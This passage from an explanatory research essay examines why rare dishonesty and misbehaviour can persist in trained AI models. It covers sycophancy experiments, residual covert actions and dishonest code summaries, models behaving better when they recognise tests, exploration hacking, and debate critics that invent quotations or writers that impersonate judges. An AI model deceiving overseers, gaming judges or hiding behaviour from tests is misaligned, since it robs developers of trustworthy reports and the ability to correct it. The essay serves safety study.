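They then trained the writer against each corrected judge with DPO. The table shows the average over three runs after 128 updates. GPT-5.6 Terra rated quality from 0 to 1.

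| Notes used to correct the judge | Three or more invented vital signs | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| From the original model | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| From the envelope | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The paper prints both sets of rewritten rules from one run. Both warn against invented vital signs, but only the rules based on envelope notes explicitly require a score of zero for any made-up set of numbers. The other rules are less explicit and leave more room for partial credit.

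A simpler method worked about as well here. The researchers labelled notes from the model trained on the uncorrected judge, without favouring rare ones. After 64 updates, one of 192 notes had three or more invented vital signs, compared with four for the envelope version and 29 for the version based on the original model's notes. The envelope did better in a simulation where the judge overrated four bad outputs by very different amounts. The model trained on that judge mostly produced the most overrated output, so labelling its answers corrected that one and missed the others.

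#### Agreement with a user's wrong answer

A second experiment tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. A Qwen3.8 model with 27 billion parameters chose between the correct answer to a trivia question and a wrong answer that the user believed. The researchers instructed the judge to reward agreement. Before training, the model chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. Training to the optimum on this judge would raise that rate to 37.7%.

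With 256 labelled answers, the error rate after training would be 2.1% if the answers came from the envelope, but still above 33% if they came from the original model. Correcting the judge completely required 116 labels, one for each possible answer to the 58 questions. Producing all of these answers took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the original model.

The researchers calculated these error rates from the model's answer probabilities, without training the model. The calculation assumes that training reaches its optimum, but a policy-gradient run may stop well before that. In the earlier example with a 5% catch rate, a lie that started at 1 in 10,000 answers needed about 2.2 million updates to reach half of all answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how to find a judge's errors than about how quickly on-policy training would exploit them.

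### Updates on similar answers

Even with an accurate judge, updates on good outputs can temporarily make a bad one more likely, because all outputs share the same weights. In *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied agents doing household tasks in a text-based game, where successive prompts are very similar and few actions are available. The agents sometimes repeated actions pointlessly, and did so more often in failed attempts than in successful ones, so GRPO should have discouraged the repetition on average. Yet some of these repetitions became more consistent during training. The researchers found that an update on one action also changed the probability of similar actions in other situations, which they call gradient coupling. Rewarding a good action can therefore raise the probability of a bad one that resembles it. This effect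 fades as the good action approaches certainty, because its advantage then approaches zero. Until then, it can keep a bad action from disappearing. For example, if a mistake always causes failure and coupling raises its logit by 0.001η per update, coupling balances the penalty for failure when the mistake's probability is about 1 in 1,000. The researchers reduced coupling by also training the model to classify actions as good or bad, which raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate on unfamiliar types of tasks from 70% to 82%.

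### What remains in frontier models?

Published results for the most capable models show large reductions in bad behaviour, but most of what remains is too common for rarity alone to explain. The clearest comparison is a 2025 study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, trained two OpenAI models to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. The training targeted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reports that covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in tests of o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% in tests of o4-mini.

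Other figures compare different models, so they don't isolate the effect of a particular kind of training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, the rate of going beyond the authorised target fell from 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a commercial blog post, cites an Anthropic system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, as showing that the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work was 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.6% for Claude Fable 5.

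| Behaviour | Earlier rate | Later rate | Cases in 100,000 answers at the later rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 before and after training | 13% | 0.4% | 400 |
| Covert actions, o4-mini before and after training | 8.7% | 0.3% | 300 |
| Dishonest code summaries, Sonnet 4.6 and Fable 5 | 65.2% | 4.6% | 4,600 |
| Exceeding the authorised target, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | 48% | 0% | Unknown |

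At a rate of 0.4%, training would still produce plenty of covert actions to penalise. With the settings used earlier (η = 0.05, Δ = 1 and one answer per update), another 100,000 answers would reduce the rate from 1 in 250 to about 1 in 10,000. Rarity therefore probably isn't the main reason covert actions remained, if training covered the same situations as the tests and the judge recognised the behaviour. If either condition failed, covert actions could persist despite being common enough to sample. Rarity could still matter if the remaining failures came from situations that training seldom included. OpenAI says rare but serious failures remained, but the overall rates don't show whether they came from such situations.

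Rarity is even less likely to explain why dishonest code summaries persist. At 4.6%, they are common enough to appear often in training, so undetected dishonesty or conflicting rewards are more likely explanations.

We can infer little about rare failures from the zero for GPT-6 Astra unless we know how many trials it is based on. After 100 trials without a failure, for example, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

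#### Rates below one in 10,000

Rarity could matter more in some of the behaviour described in Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. Monitoring found some kinds of misbehaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs. In these cases the model was trying to complete the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. If the rate were exactly 0.01%, training on another 100,000 answers under the same settings would only halve it. But Anthropic's figure does not show whether slow correction is the cause, and it depends on what the monitor can detect.

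The same card reports another problem that rarity does not explain. Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and more often goes along with system prompts that ask it to make claims it knows to be false. A system prompt is the set of instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message. If dishonesty remained only because training rarely sampled it, there would be no obvious reason for a newer model to be worse. A more likely cause is a conflict between following instructions and telling the truth.

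Behaviours much rarer than this are hard to measure. OpenAI had five of its models write new final answers in about 100,000 real conversations. An automated judge built on GPT-5 Thinking, one of the five models, then checked the answers for 19 kinds of problem. By the 3/N rule, a check of this size can easily miss behaviours rarer than about 0.003%, so it would usually miss one-in-a-million failures.

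#### When models recognise tests

A model may also have a low rate in a test because it behaves better when it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI gives this warning about the covert-action results, and its system card for GPT-6 Astra says the same problem limits what Astra's evaluations show. Transformer, a news site about AI, describes Astra as highly aware of being tested and raises the concern that it may be pretending to behave well to pass OpenAI's alignment tests.

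OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from real use and from testers trying to provoke harmful answers. This comparison doesn't show why any remaining failures occur. Monitoring in ordinary use depends less on tests, but according to the system card, Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, so monitors may miss more of its failures.

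Replaying real conversations can make tests harder to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), OpenAI researchers found that models showed signs of recognising a test about as often in replayed conversations as in real use. In eight of the 11 cases where a problem's frequency had changed by at least half between models, replay predicted the new rate better than the previous model's rate did.

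## How much lying can near-optimal training leave in an oversight game?

A model can come very close to the best possible reward and still lie regularly. Even if honesty is the best strategy in an oversight game such as debate, a model that lies with probability p loses only pΔ of average reward, where Δ is the average reward lost per lie. Arguments for debate usually rely on training ending near an equilibrium of the game. The amount of lying that remains then depends on how close training gets to the equilibrium and on the size of Δ.

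### From a tolerance to a lie rate

In an equilibrium, neither player can earn more by changing strategy while the other's stays the same. Training rarely reaches an exact equilibrium, so theorists work with approximate equilibria, in which neither player can gain more than a small amount, called the tolerance τ, by switching.

A debater that lies with probability p, and otherwise plays as well as possible, would gain pΔ by becoming fully honest. It can therefore be part of an approximate equilibrium as long as pΔ is at most τ, which means

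p ≤ τ/Δ

If training gets within 0.001 of the optimal expected reward, a lie that lowers the reward by 1 can still appear in one answer in 1,000, and a lie that lowers it by 0.1 can appear in one in 100. A lie that lowers it by 0.001 or less can appear in every answer. In a game, this loss, Δ, also depends on the opponent, so a critic that misses most lies makes Δ smaller and allows more frequent lying.

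The bound is only an upper limit on how much the debater lies, so a fully honest debater also satisfies it. It applies to reward averaged over all questions, so with τ = 0.001 and Δ = 1, the debater could lie at random in one answer out of 1,000, or in every answer to one question out of 1,000.

### What a flat reward curve can hide

Developers usually judge convergence by watching the average reward level off. To notice leftover lying this way, they would have to detect a loss of pΔ despite the noise in the reward. If the model gets 1 for winning a debate and 0 for losing, and wins three quarters of the time, its average reward over n debates has a standard error of about 0.43/√n.

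The table assumes Δ = 1. The third column gives the number of debates at which the loss from lying equals two standard errors. The last column gives the number of answers that a reader who recognises every lie would need to read for a 95% chance of finding one.

| p | Loss of average reward | Debates needed to see the loss | Answers needed to find a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 7,500 | 300 |
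| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 750,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 75 million | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000001 | 750 billion | 3 million |

Even the third column is optimistic, because it assumes that the developer knows how much reward a fully honest model would get. The developer sees only whether reward is still rising. In the two-output example, the remaining loss after long training is about 1/(2ηt), so it halves over the second half of a run, and the improvement in that half is as large as the loss that remains. If the developer sees no improvement in that half, the remaining loss could still be as large as the largest improvement they would fail to notice.

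The debate experiment by Kenton and colleagues gives an idea of realistic noise. They pooled four debate runs to estimate peak accuracy, and the 95% interval still reached about one percentage point below the estimate. They say their method overstates certainty because it treats several answers to the same question as independent. If a reward curve were equally noisy, a rise of half a point would be hard to see. A remaining loss of half a point allows lies in one answer out of 200 if each has a gap of 1, or in one out of 20 if each has a gap of 0.1.

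### A safety case that depends on convergence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debate and has to defend four claims:

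1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the game, so no other policy, however different, would earn much more.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training during deployment keeps the error rate below a set limit.
4. At that error rate, the agent can't cause unacceptable harm.

Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, and they don't claim that debate removes every error. They also say the argument is not strong with current techniques.

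For the first claim, they cite diminishing returns and outputs that look roughly reasonable as evidence that training has settled. They use this only to argue for a local equilibrium, where small changes to the policy don't help, and they argue separately that the equilibrium is also global. But diminishing returns are weak evidence even of a local equilibrium. When the loss shrinks as 1/t, returns diminish throughout training, including while the model still lies often.

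#### Exploration guarantees

Buhl and colleagues' main worry about the global claim is exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids trying some high-reward strategy so that training can't reinforce it. A debater might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. They therefore require an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model is not giving up substantial reward by leaving strategies untried. They don't yet know how to get one. One of their ideas is to freeze the first debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is evidence that it wasn't exploration hacking.

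Such a guarantee would help with a model that is stuck on a much worse answer because it rarely tries the honest one, but it would do little about rare lies. A model that lies once in 10,000 answers gives up only 0.0001 of reward when Δ is 1. That loss is not substantial in practice, so the model would pass the test without having hidden anything.

### When single errors do little damage

The third and fourth claims are meant to make the leftover errors tolerable. Buhl and colleagues borrow the AI researcher Paul Christiano's idea of a low-stakes setting, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. A developer who keeps training the model on what it does in deployment can then correct bad behaviour before the damage adds up.

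The research agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developer then resets the datacentre. The developer uses debate to evaluate every action the agent takes, and uses the results for further training at regular intervals. The finished paper is checked more extensively, and the developer uses it only if it passes several separate debates.

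This is called online training, and it greatly increases the number of answers sampled for training. Suppose a deployed model lies once in 10,000 answers and gives a billion answers. Without further training, it tells about 100,000 lies. If debate catches every lie and each answer produces one update with η = 0.05 and Δ = 1, it tells about 92, and its lie rate ends near one in 100 million. With one update of the same size for every 512 answers, it tells about 15,000. These figures include only direct pressure on a single kind of lie, but they support the safety case, because in a low-stakes setting the lies that matter in total are also the ones that appear in training.

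The reply has a limit that Buhl and colleagues express in a formula. Let D be the most damage that one decision can do, m the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, and T the total number of decisions. The total damage, compared with a perfectly aligned system, is then at most on the order of

D × m × √T + D × (error rate) × T

The first term covers the time that online training needs to adapt. When divided by T, it shrinks toward zero as use grows. The second term covers errors that remain in the approximate equilibrium, and it grows in proportion to use. More deployment reduces the second term per decision only if online training lowers the error rate, as in the example above. Online training won't lower the rate of lies that debate doesn't catch.

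#### Errors that come together

The fourth claim also requires that the errors in any one run stay below the number needed for effective sabotage. Buhl and colleagues propose using the error rate and the number of actions to calculate how many bad actions to expect. Suppose a run has 10,000 actions, effective sabotage takes 30 bad ones, and the error rate is one in 1,000. A run then has ten bad actions on average, and if errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more is about one in four million.

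But an agent that behaves perfectly in 999 runs and takes 10,000 bad actions in the last one would have the same error rate, so an average over runs can't distinguish the two agents. Retraining in the middle of a run might stop the second agent, if the debates reveal the bad actions and the update comes soon enough. Repeating the final check helps against random misses. If each debate catches a false paper half the time and the misses are independent, all ten of ten debates will miss it about once in 1,000 times. But all ten can miss it if the judge has a blind spot.

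#### When one lie is too many

Buhl and colleagues accept that the third and fourth claims fail in high-stakes settings, where one error can cause great harm. The first lie may do that harm before training can respond to it.

If an organisation wants the chance of any lie in a million decisions to be below 1%, the lie rate has to be below about one in 100 million. Direct pressure with the earlier settings takes about a billion updates to reach that rate, and the roughly 92 lies told during those updates have to occur where they can do no harm. The training questions also have to include the circumstances in which the lie would appear. If a lie depends on an unusual high-stakes situation, low-stakes training may never elicit it.

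Buhl and colleagues suggest two ways to extend the argument, though they are far from confident in either. The developer could have the model generate many candidate actions and apply debate to them before the model carries any out. Human judges might also make fewer mistakes about more severe errors, in which case the errors that remain would tend to be harmless. They also point out that an early, carefully contained system might do valuable safety research in a low-stakes setting, which would help with later systems that are harder to contain.

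### What a theorem about debate can promise

The second claim needs a proof that near-equilibrium play implies mostly correct answers. Buhl and colleagues had in mind the protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025). It is meant to prevent obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater splits a false claim into many parts and neither side can find the false one. For example, a debater could argue that a large number is prime by dividing the possible factors into ranges and claiming that each range contains none. A quick test may show both debaters that the number is not prime, but finding a range that contains a factor can be practically impossible.

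In the new protocol, a prover answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims. An estimator only has to give the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim to examine and predicts whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, earning a reward if the prediction is right. This continues for several rounds until a human judges the last subclaim directly. If nobody can locate a flaw in the argument, the prover can't reliably predict the direction of the estimator's errors, so it gains little by hiding the flaw.

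The theorem by Brown-Cohen and colleagues requires arguments to be stable. An argument has stability s if errors of at most x in its subclaims' probabilities change its conclusion with probability at most s × x. They give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug. If two thirds of the studies do, s is 4. The theorem also assumes that the prover can answer the subclaims in its own argument.

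With d rounds of decomposition, an always-correct prover earns about

Δ = 1/s^(d+1)

more than an always-wrong one, provided that the estimator responds well. The theorem covers approximate equilibria in which the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator responds to it. Choose an error level e. If the tolerance is below e × Δ, and the assumptions about the arguments hold for all but a fraction e × Δ of questions, then in every such equilibrium the prover answers more than 1 − 5e of the questions correctly.

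The proof compares two payoffs. An honest prover can secure at least Δ(1 − 2e). A prover that is wrong on a fraction w of questions gets at most Δ(1 − w) plus a small slack, because the estimator has limited computing power. Neither player can be more than τ away from its best response, so

w ≤ 2e + slack/Δ + 2τ/Δ

The last term is twice the earlier bound because both players can fall short of optimal play. Setting the slack to e × Δ and keeping τ below that gives the 5e.

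So the theorem limits wrong answers without excluding them, and keeping them rare can require a very small tolerance. With s = 4 and four rounds, Δ is 1/1,024, and the tolerance has to be below about one five-millionth to guarantee at most one wrong answer in 1,000. A stricter guarantee may also need a larger estimator. The size that the proof allows for grows as 1/e², so a tenfold lower error rate allows for an estimator 100 times as large.

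Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers can tell from the prover's average payoff whether training has succeeded. In this example, giving one wrong answer in 1,000 instead of none changes that payoff by about one millionth, so developers could use it to detect frequent errors but hardly rare ones.

They do address the size of the reward gap. In ordinary recursive debate with ten subclaims per round and four rounds, an opponent that picks subclaims at random finds a single flaw in one debate out of 10,000. In their protocol, with s = 4, training needs on the order of 4⁴, or 256, debates to get a useful signal. But this count assumes a prover that lies often. If the prover lies once in 10,000 answers, it would take about 2.6 million debates to get 256 that contain a lie.

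### The critic learns from the same lies

The theorem assumes an opponent that responds well, but the opponent has to learn to do so. It can practise catching a lie only when the other debater tells one. In the general policy-gradient formula, the update to how the opponent acts in a situation is proportional to the probability of reaching that situation. Here the situation is that the other debater has just lied, so the opponent's training signal contains the same factor p.

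Suppose a lie appears in a fraction p of debates, and the critic exposes it with probability q, earning 1 more for exposing it than for missing it. The log-odds of exposing it rise by about 2ηpq(1 − q) per debate, where η is the learning rate. At η = 0.05, the critic needs to face about 266 lies to improve from 10% to 90%. That takes about 2,700 debates if one in ten contains the lie, and 2.7 million if one in 10,000 does.

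When the model and the critic both learn, the critic has fewer lies to learn from as training continues. Suppose a lie starts with a probability of one in 100 and the critic starts by catching it 10% of the time. An uncaught lie gets the same reward as the truth, and a caught one gets 1 less. By the time the lie's probability has fallen to one in 1,000, the critic catches it about 39% of the time. This rises to 65% at one in 10,000 and 78% at one in 100,000, but each tenfold drop takes longer than the last. A lie that starts at one in a million hardly trains either the model or the critic, so the critic would have to generalise from other lies to catch it.

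If 9,999 answers out of 10,000 are true, the critic spends nearly all of its training arguing against true answers. Because it gets a higher reward when the judge rejects an answer, it mostly learns to make true answers look false. Some of those skills may help it argue against lies, but others only exploit the judge.

### When checking has a cost

So far the critic has lost nothing by looking for lies. Game theorists study the alternative as an inspection game, in which one player decides whether to cheat and the other decides whether to pay for a check. Let a check cost k, find every lie, and pay W when it finds one. A check then earns

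pW − k

on average, which is positive only if p is above k/W. With k = 0.01 and W = 1, checking stops paying once fewer than one answer in 100 is a lie.

Suppose that an uncaught lie earns B more than the truth and a caught lie earns C less. If the critic never checked, lying would pay. If it always checked, the other player would stop lying, and checking would no longer be worth its cost. The only exact equilibrium is in between, where

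p = k/W and the critic checks a fraction B/(B + C) of answers

Lying therefore persists even with a tolerance of zero. At this equilibrium, a lie earns as much as the truth on average, so Δ is zero and policy gradient exerts no pressure against lying. Raising the penalty C lowers the fraction of answers that the critic checks but leaves the lie rate unchanged. To reduce the lie rate, the developer has to lower k, which is what the critic loses by checking, or raise W, its reward for finding a lie. If uncaught lies earn no bonus, full honesty is also an equilibrium, but so is any lie rate up to k/W with a critic that never checks.

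The payoffs in prover-estimator debate include no penalty for checking, and Kenton and colleagues let their critic reason at any length in private. But a word limit, say 100 words, can discourage checking indirectly, because the critic may have to choose between explaining a real flaw and bluffing. Suppose the critic wins with a real flaw whenever one exists, while a bluff fools the judge one time in 20. Looking for flaws then wins more often than bluffing only if more than one answer in 20 is wrong. The success rate of the bluff plays the same role as k/W, and a better judge lowers it. A developer who penalized long reasoning to save computing power would penalize checking directly.

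### What happened when researchers trained debaters

Kenton and colleagues provide the most favourable evidence so far. They started from a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, with half used for training and half for testing. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself. It never saw the correct answers, so the researchers could measure how well it was doing.

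| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Comparison with the correct answer | 1 | 77.3% |

Without a critic, the writer learned to impersonate the judge or an opponent in comments inside its solutions. About 90% of its answers contained such comments after 30% of training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's own explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the impersonation did not appear late in training.

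In another test, the researchers instructed the writer to give wrong answers. Accuracy started far lower, but training raised it to about the same peak as without the instruction. This is good evidence that debate can remove common bad answers when solving the problem is an easier way to win. It is not evidence about rare bad answers, because about a quarter of the answers were still wrong at the best point of the debate runs.

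The debate runs also show that a plateau is weak evidence of near-optimal training. Accuracy levelled off after about 40% of training. The researchers matched writers and critics from different stages of training against each other to check whether they were still learning, and the results were fairly stable from the same point on, with no clear cycles. Yet rewarding correct answers directly produced a peak accuracy 2.6 percentage points higher. The researchers don't know why debate didn't reach that level.

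The critic did not become honest. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but the reward favoured attacking them, and it went from conceding often to conceding rarely. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and used capital letters for emphasis. In a separate experiment, they rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the right verdict, whichever side that supported. It learned this only slowly, although a critic trained just to classify solutions as right or wrong did well.

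In their summary, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible regardless of guilt. They mostly accept a critic that lies, because the developer deploys only the writer's first answer. They worry more that the word limit they needed to control the critic could also prevent it from explaining a subtle flaw, the sort a rare lie might contain.

#### A critic that beats the judge

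Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment in which another group trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on easier competition problems, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. The writer became more accurate than it did with the judge alone, but less accurate than with rewards based on the correct answers. In a version with four turns, the judge began to reject many more correct solutions after about 50 training steps. The critic had learned to call a solution correct at first and then call it wrong in the last turn, when the writer could no longer reply.

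The writer kept improving, so right answers must still have earned more reward than wrong ones. But a judge that rejects both narrows that gap, and the tolerance bound then allows more wrong answers at the same distance from equilibrium. Kenton and colleagues suspect that Qwen3 was already too good at these problems, which led the other group to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. That group ran each version with only one random seed, so the comparison is tentative.

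#### Incentives that training didn't follow

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained a prover and an estimator to play Brown-Cohen and colleagues' game. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and reading-comprehension questions about long passages. Larger commercial models judged the final subclaims. Guan and Hou updated the estimator every iteration to make its probabilities more accurate, and the prover every fifth iteration with GRPO.

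Neither player learned much. In the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward stayed mostly below zero. The prover's policy barely changed. A transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model shows one reason. The prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability of about one half.

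Guan and Hou conclude that gradient-based training may not find an equilibrium even if its incentives are good. They attribute the failure more to the structure of the problem than to scale, but their experiment can't separate the two. The smallest model trained for at most 100 iterations per run, which gave the prover only about 20 updates. The 8-billion-parameter model took four days to complete 120 iterations. They also kept the debates shallow, and they say the results do not refute the theory. The results do show that a reward curve can be flat because the players have hardly begun to learn the game.

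Debate has also given mixed results in the kind of work the safety case is about. In *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate helps a judge spot sabotaged AI safety research. They did not train the debaters, and they found little or no benefit over a judge working alone.
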